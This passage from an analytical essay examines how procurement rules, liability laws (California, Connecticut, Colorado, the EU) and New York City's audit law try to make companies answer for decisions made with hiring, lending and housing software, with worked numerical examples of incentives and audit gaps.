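Procurement rules are better evidence of demand than general statements about responsible AI, because a vendor that fails to meet them can lose the sale. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires federal agencies to name officials who are accountable for their use of AI, give certain uses a named owner, keep an internal register of those uses, and report new high-risk uses. The standard binds the central government bodies known as non-corporate Commonwealth entities, according to the Australian Government Architecture.

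The Louis case left open who at Metropolitan had chosen the cut-off of 443, which a named owner would answer. But naming an owner achieves little if that person cannot change the settings or stop the system, and an internal register does not help members of the public who can't see it.

Certification bodies write similar rules, which private buyers can then require vendors to follow. A draft requirement from HITRUST, which certifies information security, calls for logs showing when each request reached the AI model, which user account made it, where it came from, the exact output and the model version. An investigator could use these logs to establish what the software told a particular employee on a particular day. To find out why the company refused an applicant, the investigator would also need to know what cut-off was in use at the time, who set it and what the employee did next.

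Buyers' requirements can also concern money more than records. Armilla says that Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, are making AI insurance a standard condition of purchase. The claim comes from a sales pitch that names no buyer and asks vendors whether they have "a deal waiting on proof of AI coverage". If the claim is accurate, these companies want to be sure that a vendor can pay for its mistakes. They would get traceability only to the extent that the insurer required it.

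*Accountability Gaps* suggests that buyers ask for more: a clause stating who is responsible for the model's outputs, notice of important changes to the model, evidence of bias testing, and a right to audit. A buyer that wanted accuracy could use all four, but one that wanted to avoid blame might accept the responsibility clause if it named the vendor, and drop the rest for a lower price.

ElevenLabs' decision to get certified suggests that at least one vendor expected assurance to be worth its cost, whether through sales, cheaper insurance or fewer failures. It does not show that customers pay more for good records. The Geneva Association's survey was about insurance, and Armilla's claim is about proof of cover. Neither compares the sales or prices of products that differ only in how well they record decisions.

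Public tenders could provide that comparison. Where a government gives points for logging and named responsibility, comparing the winning bid with the losing ones shows how much more it paid for a better score. If customers renewed their contracts and kept paying for detailed logs after the first year, when they knew what the logs could reveal about their own decisions, that would be good evidence that they wanted to be able to answer for those decisions.

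## Laws that attach responsibility to a named party

In the earlier model of a purchase, the buyer preferred the opaque system because it would bear 50% of the blame for any harm, compared with 90% for the traceable one. Legislatures have tried several ways to change that comparison. Some laws bar the defense that a machine made the decision. Others count missing evidence against the company that should have it, or require audits, notices and human review. Most of these laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The best evidence comes from New York City, which has required audits of some hiring software since 2023.

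### Removing the excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) is the most direct ban on blaming AI for harm. The governor approved it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The ban, now in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

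The ban, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", covers both vendors and buyers. Defendants can still deny causing the harm or argue that nobody could have foreseen it. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state Senate amended the bill to make clear that they can also blame another person or company. If a case like Louis arose in California, Metropolitan could still argue that SafeRent wrote the formula, and SafeRent could still argue that Metropolitan chose the cut-off.

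California has barred the excuse that software acted on its own, but few companies seem to need it. SafeRent, SCHUFA and Workday all pointed to their customers instead. Air Canada came closer to that excuse when it argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, and it lost without any such statute. The ban also cannot stop jurors from feeling less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, as Bigman's participants did without a lawyer prompting them.

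Connecticut's governor signed a law about hiring software in May 2026 (Proskauer, *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, 2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) provides that, since 1 October, an employer's use of such software "shall not be a defense against a complaint alleging a discriminatory practice". This sentence appears in the part of the state's discrimination law that covers employers and their agents, and a similar one covers discrimination based on sexual orientation. The parts that cover employment agencies and people who help others to discriminate have no such sentence. A recruitment agency might argue that the legislature left it out on purpose, but the agency would still have to persuade a court that using software is a defence.

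The Connecticut legislature had heard the case for such a rule in testimony on a separate bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The testimony warned that employers could "hide behind AI" because courts often look for intent to discriminate, which software does not have.

Connecticut law also gives employers a reason to find out what their software does. A court may consider an employer's tests for bias, including how recent and thorough they were, their results and how the employer responded. An employer that wants credit for its tests will normally have to show them to the other side, so it can't keep them secret as Workday did. If the employer found a problem and ignored it, the tests would hurt its case. An employer that never tested can't get that credit, but the law does not treat the lack of a test as proof of discrimination.

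From October 2027, Connecticut employers must also tell applicants in writing, before making a decision, that they use such software, what it is called and what kinds of personal data it analyses. The vendor can take over this duty by contract. The contract must state clearly which duties have moved, so a lawyer or regulator could at least establish who should have sent the notice.

Neither state's ban does much about missing records. Suppose half of the opaque system's advantage in the model comes from the excuse that a machine decided, and half from the victim's difficulty in proving anything. Barring the excuse would raise the buyer's share of the blame from 50% to 70%. The opaque system would then cost the buyer $700 per decision and the traceable one $750, so the buyer would still choose the opaque system.

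### Making missing records costly

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closer to the rule about missing records in the model. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier in two ways:

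- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

The defendant can try to rebut either presumption. The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a vendor that never created a log may be in a better position than one that created a log and refuses to hand it over. If no log exists, the claimant would have to rely on the second presumption, which requires more proof.

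The directive will not help most of the people in the lending and hiring cases described here. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Under its preamble, discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves, so a refused loan or job is usually outside it. It makes manufacturers, importers and other suppliers liable, but not businesses that only use the product. A landlord who buys a screening tool therefore faces no new liability, although a vendor of medical or driving software does.

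In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, under which courts could order the users of high-risk AI systems, including companies that had bought them, to disclose evidence, as well as the makers. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on buyers, which it calls deployers, if they use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The vendor must build the system to log events automatically, and the deployer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role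 in it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Mary Louis went to court about a year after she was refused housing, and a landlord that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them by then.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in hiring and lending. The duties would be only four months old even on the original timetable, too recent to show whether buyers choose different systems because of them.

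### Requiring audits and notices

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on publicity. Since July 2023, an employer may not use certain hiring or promotion software unless it has had a bias audit in the past year and information about the result is public, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also notify candidates. The law does not forbid using a tool that does badly in its audit.

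The audits report an "impact ratio", which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these audits in late 2023 as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students typically clicked through more than 15 pages without finding anything.

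The law makes it impossible to tell whether these numbers reflect mass disobedience. It applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer that had posted nothing might use no software, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

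The definition also gives employers a reason to describe a tool as advisory and add nominal human review, because it covers only tools that dominate the decision. An employer that lets a score decide must publish an audit, but it can avoid the law by writing a policy that gives a recruiter's opinion equal weight, even if the recruiter agrees with the score every time. Nobody has shown how many employers did this deliberately.

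Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some employers paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense because a discrimination suit that used it as evidence could cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. Withholding would also help explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios they found in published reports were below 0.8.

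The results were worse in a larger collection of 116 audits, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year gathering for *Auditing the Audits*. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report says more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all such software falls under the law.

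Gerchick and colleagues also found that an audit could follow the rules and still reveal little. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range of success rates that would be possible if all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

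Suppose the tool in the example above also judged 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the success rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1. In the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed the unidentified applicants resembled the rest.

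Some auditors used invented applicants because they had too little real data, and in at least one case they generated the scores with a random-number function. Employers may pool their data with data from other users of the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own decisions.

For tools that produce a score, there is a further gap. The audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. In this invented example, the audit finds perfect equality:

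| Invented figures | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median, as in the audit | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Scored above the employer's cut-off | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The employer sets the cut-off, and the audit does not test it. An employer could therefore publish a clean audit of the vendor's formula even if its cut-off excluded most of the women.

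Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place.

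Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm performs bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. They also report that the department denied there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Those refusals leave the main weakness in place, because applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer used.

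### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care, run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems (Davis Polk, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case in April 2026. A federal court suspended enforcement three days later (National Law Review, 2026). In May the state replaced the law, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026).

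The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers jobs, housing, loans and several other fields, but excludes content moderation. The state's attorney general must write detailed rules by that date and published a draft in August, with a public hearing set for 26 October (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026)).

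Colorado's law avoids New York's problem with scope. It applies if the software's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the result, including by scoring or ranking people, so an employer cannot escape it just by giving a recruiter's opinion equal weight.

A tenant in Mary Louis's position would get a notice within 30 days describing the software's role in the decision to refuse her. She could ask for the software's name, version and developer, and she could correct factual errors about herself but not the score. She could also ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines as review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision, understands the main factors behind the output, considers the available primary evidence and does not "default to the system output". References showing 16 years of rent payments would presumably count as primary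 evidence. A landlord could no longer simply reply that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

But the landlord has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the tenant cannot sue if the landlord refuses. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct the violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee's time.

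The record-keeping duty is also modest. For three years, companies must keep the records they need to demonstrate compliance. The law's examples are version numbers, lists of software changes and documents about corrective measures, and they don't include a log showing who chose the landlord's cut-off.

The sections on liability could have a greater effect on agreements between buyers and vendors. Using software "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" any legal obligation. In a discrimination case, the court divides the fault between the company that made the system and the company that used it. A contract in which one company promises to pay for the other's own discrimination is void.

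Suppose applicants win $2 million, and the court finds the landlord 30% at fault and the vendor 70%. The landlord owes $600,000 and can no longer make the vendor pay it, even if their contract says it must. The law still lets the landlord buy insurance. Both companies also benefit from records that prove the other's share of the fault.

Dividing responsibility this way can leave the applicants with part of the loss if the vendor cannot pay its share. The new law does not itself make either company liable for the whole award. If no other law does, and the vendor has only $500,000, the applicants collect $1.1 million of their $2 million.

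### Requiring a human

Many laws deal with the risk of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they overestimate people's ability to oversee algorithms. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Research on how people use algorithms has found that they often defer to wrong recommendations, and that when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

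Green's second argument is that a rule requiring human oversight gives false reassurance if the oversight does not work. An agency can use the promise that a person will check a tool to justify adopting one that would otherwise look unacceptable. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who should have caught the error. The law has then created what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

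One reply is that these failures come from bad working conditions, and that people can review decisions well if they have time, information and the power to refuse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found some support for this at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some cases. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

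They could do this because they had other evidence, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has no comparable evidence to check the software's answer against. The study also covers only one agency, whose staff knew the work before the tool arrived. It shows that useful review is possible, which is consistent with Green's argument, but not that a law can produce such review by requiring companies to appoint a reviewer.

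Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before an agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This would make the people who buy the system answer for that decision, much as Danaher's safeguards do.

Colorado's definition of meaningful review and the AI Act's requirement that reviewers have competence and authority address part of the criticism. Neither sets a minimum time for a review or requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. A regulator could test this cheaply by adding files with known mistakes to the reviewers' work and counting how many they correct. If they correct almost none, the company should not be able to cite the reviewers as a safeguard.

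Cost is a weaker objection than it seems, at least for review on request. If a large landlord refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 2% of them ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 100 hours a year. But the low number of requests also limits what the right achieves, because the other 9,800 applicants get no review.

### Explanations that look fair

A company can obey a duty to explain and still mislead. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) demonstrates this with software that searches for simple sets of rules that imitate an opaque model. Many sets can imitate the same model about equally well, and some look much fairer than the model, so a dishonest company could present one of those as the explanation. The software found such rules for models trained on standard data about income and reoffending.

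An explanation can closely match a model's decisions and still hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the company explains the model with a set of rules that approves 50 of each, the explanation shows no gap, yet the rules need to differ from the model on only ten men and ten women. The company could truthfully report that its explanation matches 90% of the model's decisions. In general, if two groups are the same size, an explanation can hide the whole gap between them by differing from the model on a percentage of cases equal to half the gap.

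The demonstration shows that a company could do this, but doesn't establish that any company has. It also suggests a defence, because an auditor with access to the model's decisions can calculate the gap directly and ignore the explanation. A refused applicant sees only her own case and cannot make that calculation, so explanations to individuals need support from someone who can inspect the records of many decisions.

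Requiring explanations could also harm the people they are meant to help, even when companies are honest. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) model two firms competing for customers with different preferences, while a regulator decides how much the firms must explain. They found that requiring full explanations can leave both the firms and their customers worse off, because it removes one way the firms can differ and so changes how they compete on everything else.

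This result shows what can happen under particular assumptions, and it applies best to markets in which customers can compare companies and switch between them. Job applicants do not choose the employer's screening software and usually cannot compare its explanations with a rival's before applying. They may also need an explanation to discover that the employer broke the law, and that discovery partly benefits other applicants. The model is a better argument against requiring the fullest possible explanation of every product than against requiring the short list of reasons that American lenders must give.

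### Unread logs and unused tools

Records do not make anyone answer for a decision unless somebody reads them. New York's experience suggests this is a serious problem. The city reviewed 32 audits that employers had published, yet it missed most of the potential faults that the Comptroller found. Logs that a company keeps private are harder to check, and even an insurer that requires them may ask only for proof that logging is on.

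A law could deal with this by specifying who reads the log and when. For example, it might require a company to retrieve the log for a random sample of refusals each quarter, or to produce it within 30 days of a complaint. Regulators could then treat a log as missing if it doesn't show basic facts, such as who set the cut-off. The EU's product liability rules do something similar for injuries, because a claimant's lawyer has a strong reason to read whatever the court orders the company to disclose.

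Businesses object that more liability will deter useful tools. Connecticut's largest business group, CBIA, opposed the state's rules on hiring software, warning in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that they could discourage technology designed to reduce bias. Connecticut only stopped employers from using the software as a defence. It did not introduce strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. But the objection has some force against any rule that makes a machine's mistakes easier to prove than a person's.

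Suppose an employer's recruiters reject 40 people a year for discriminatory reasons, and software would reject only 20. Each proven case costs the employer $10,000. If applicants can prove only 10% of the cases involving recruiters, the recruiters' discrimination costs the employer $40,000 a year. If good records let applicants prove every case involving the software, its discrimination would cost $200,000. The employer will keep its recruiters, although they discriminate against twice as many people. A law requiring similar records of human decisions would reduce this incentive. Weakening the rules for software would remove it, but more discrimination would go unpunished.

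Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers had stepped back from the tools even though the city had not brought any enforcement action. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants gained depends on how those employers chose people instead, and the law did not require an audit of those methods.
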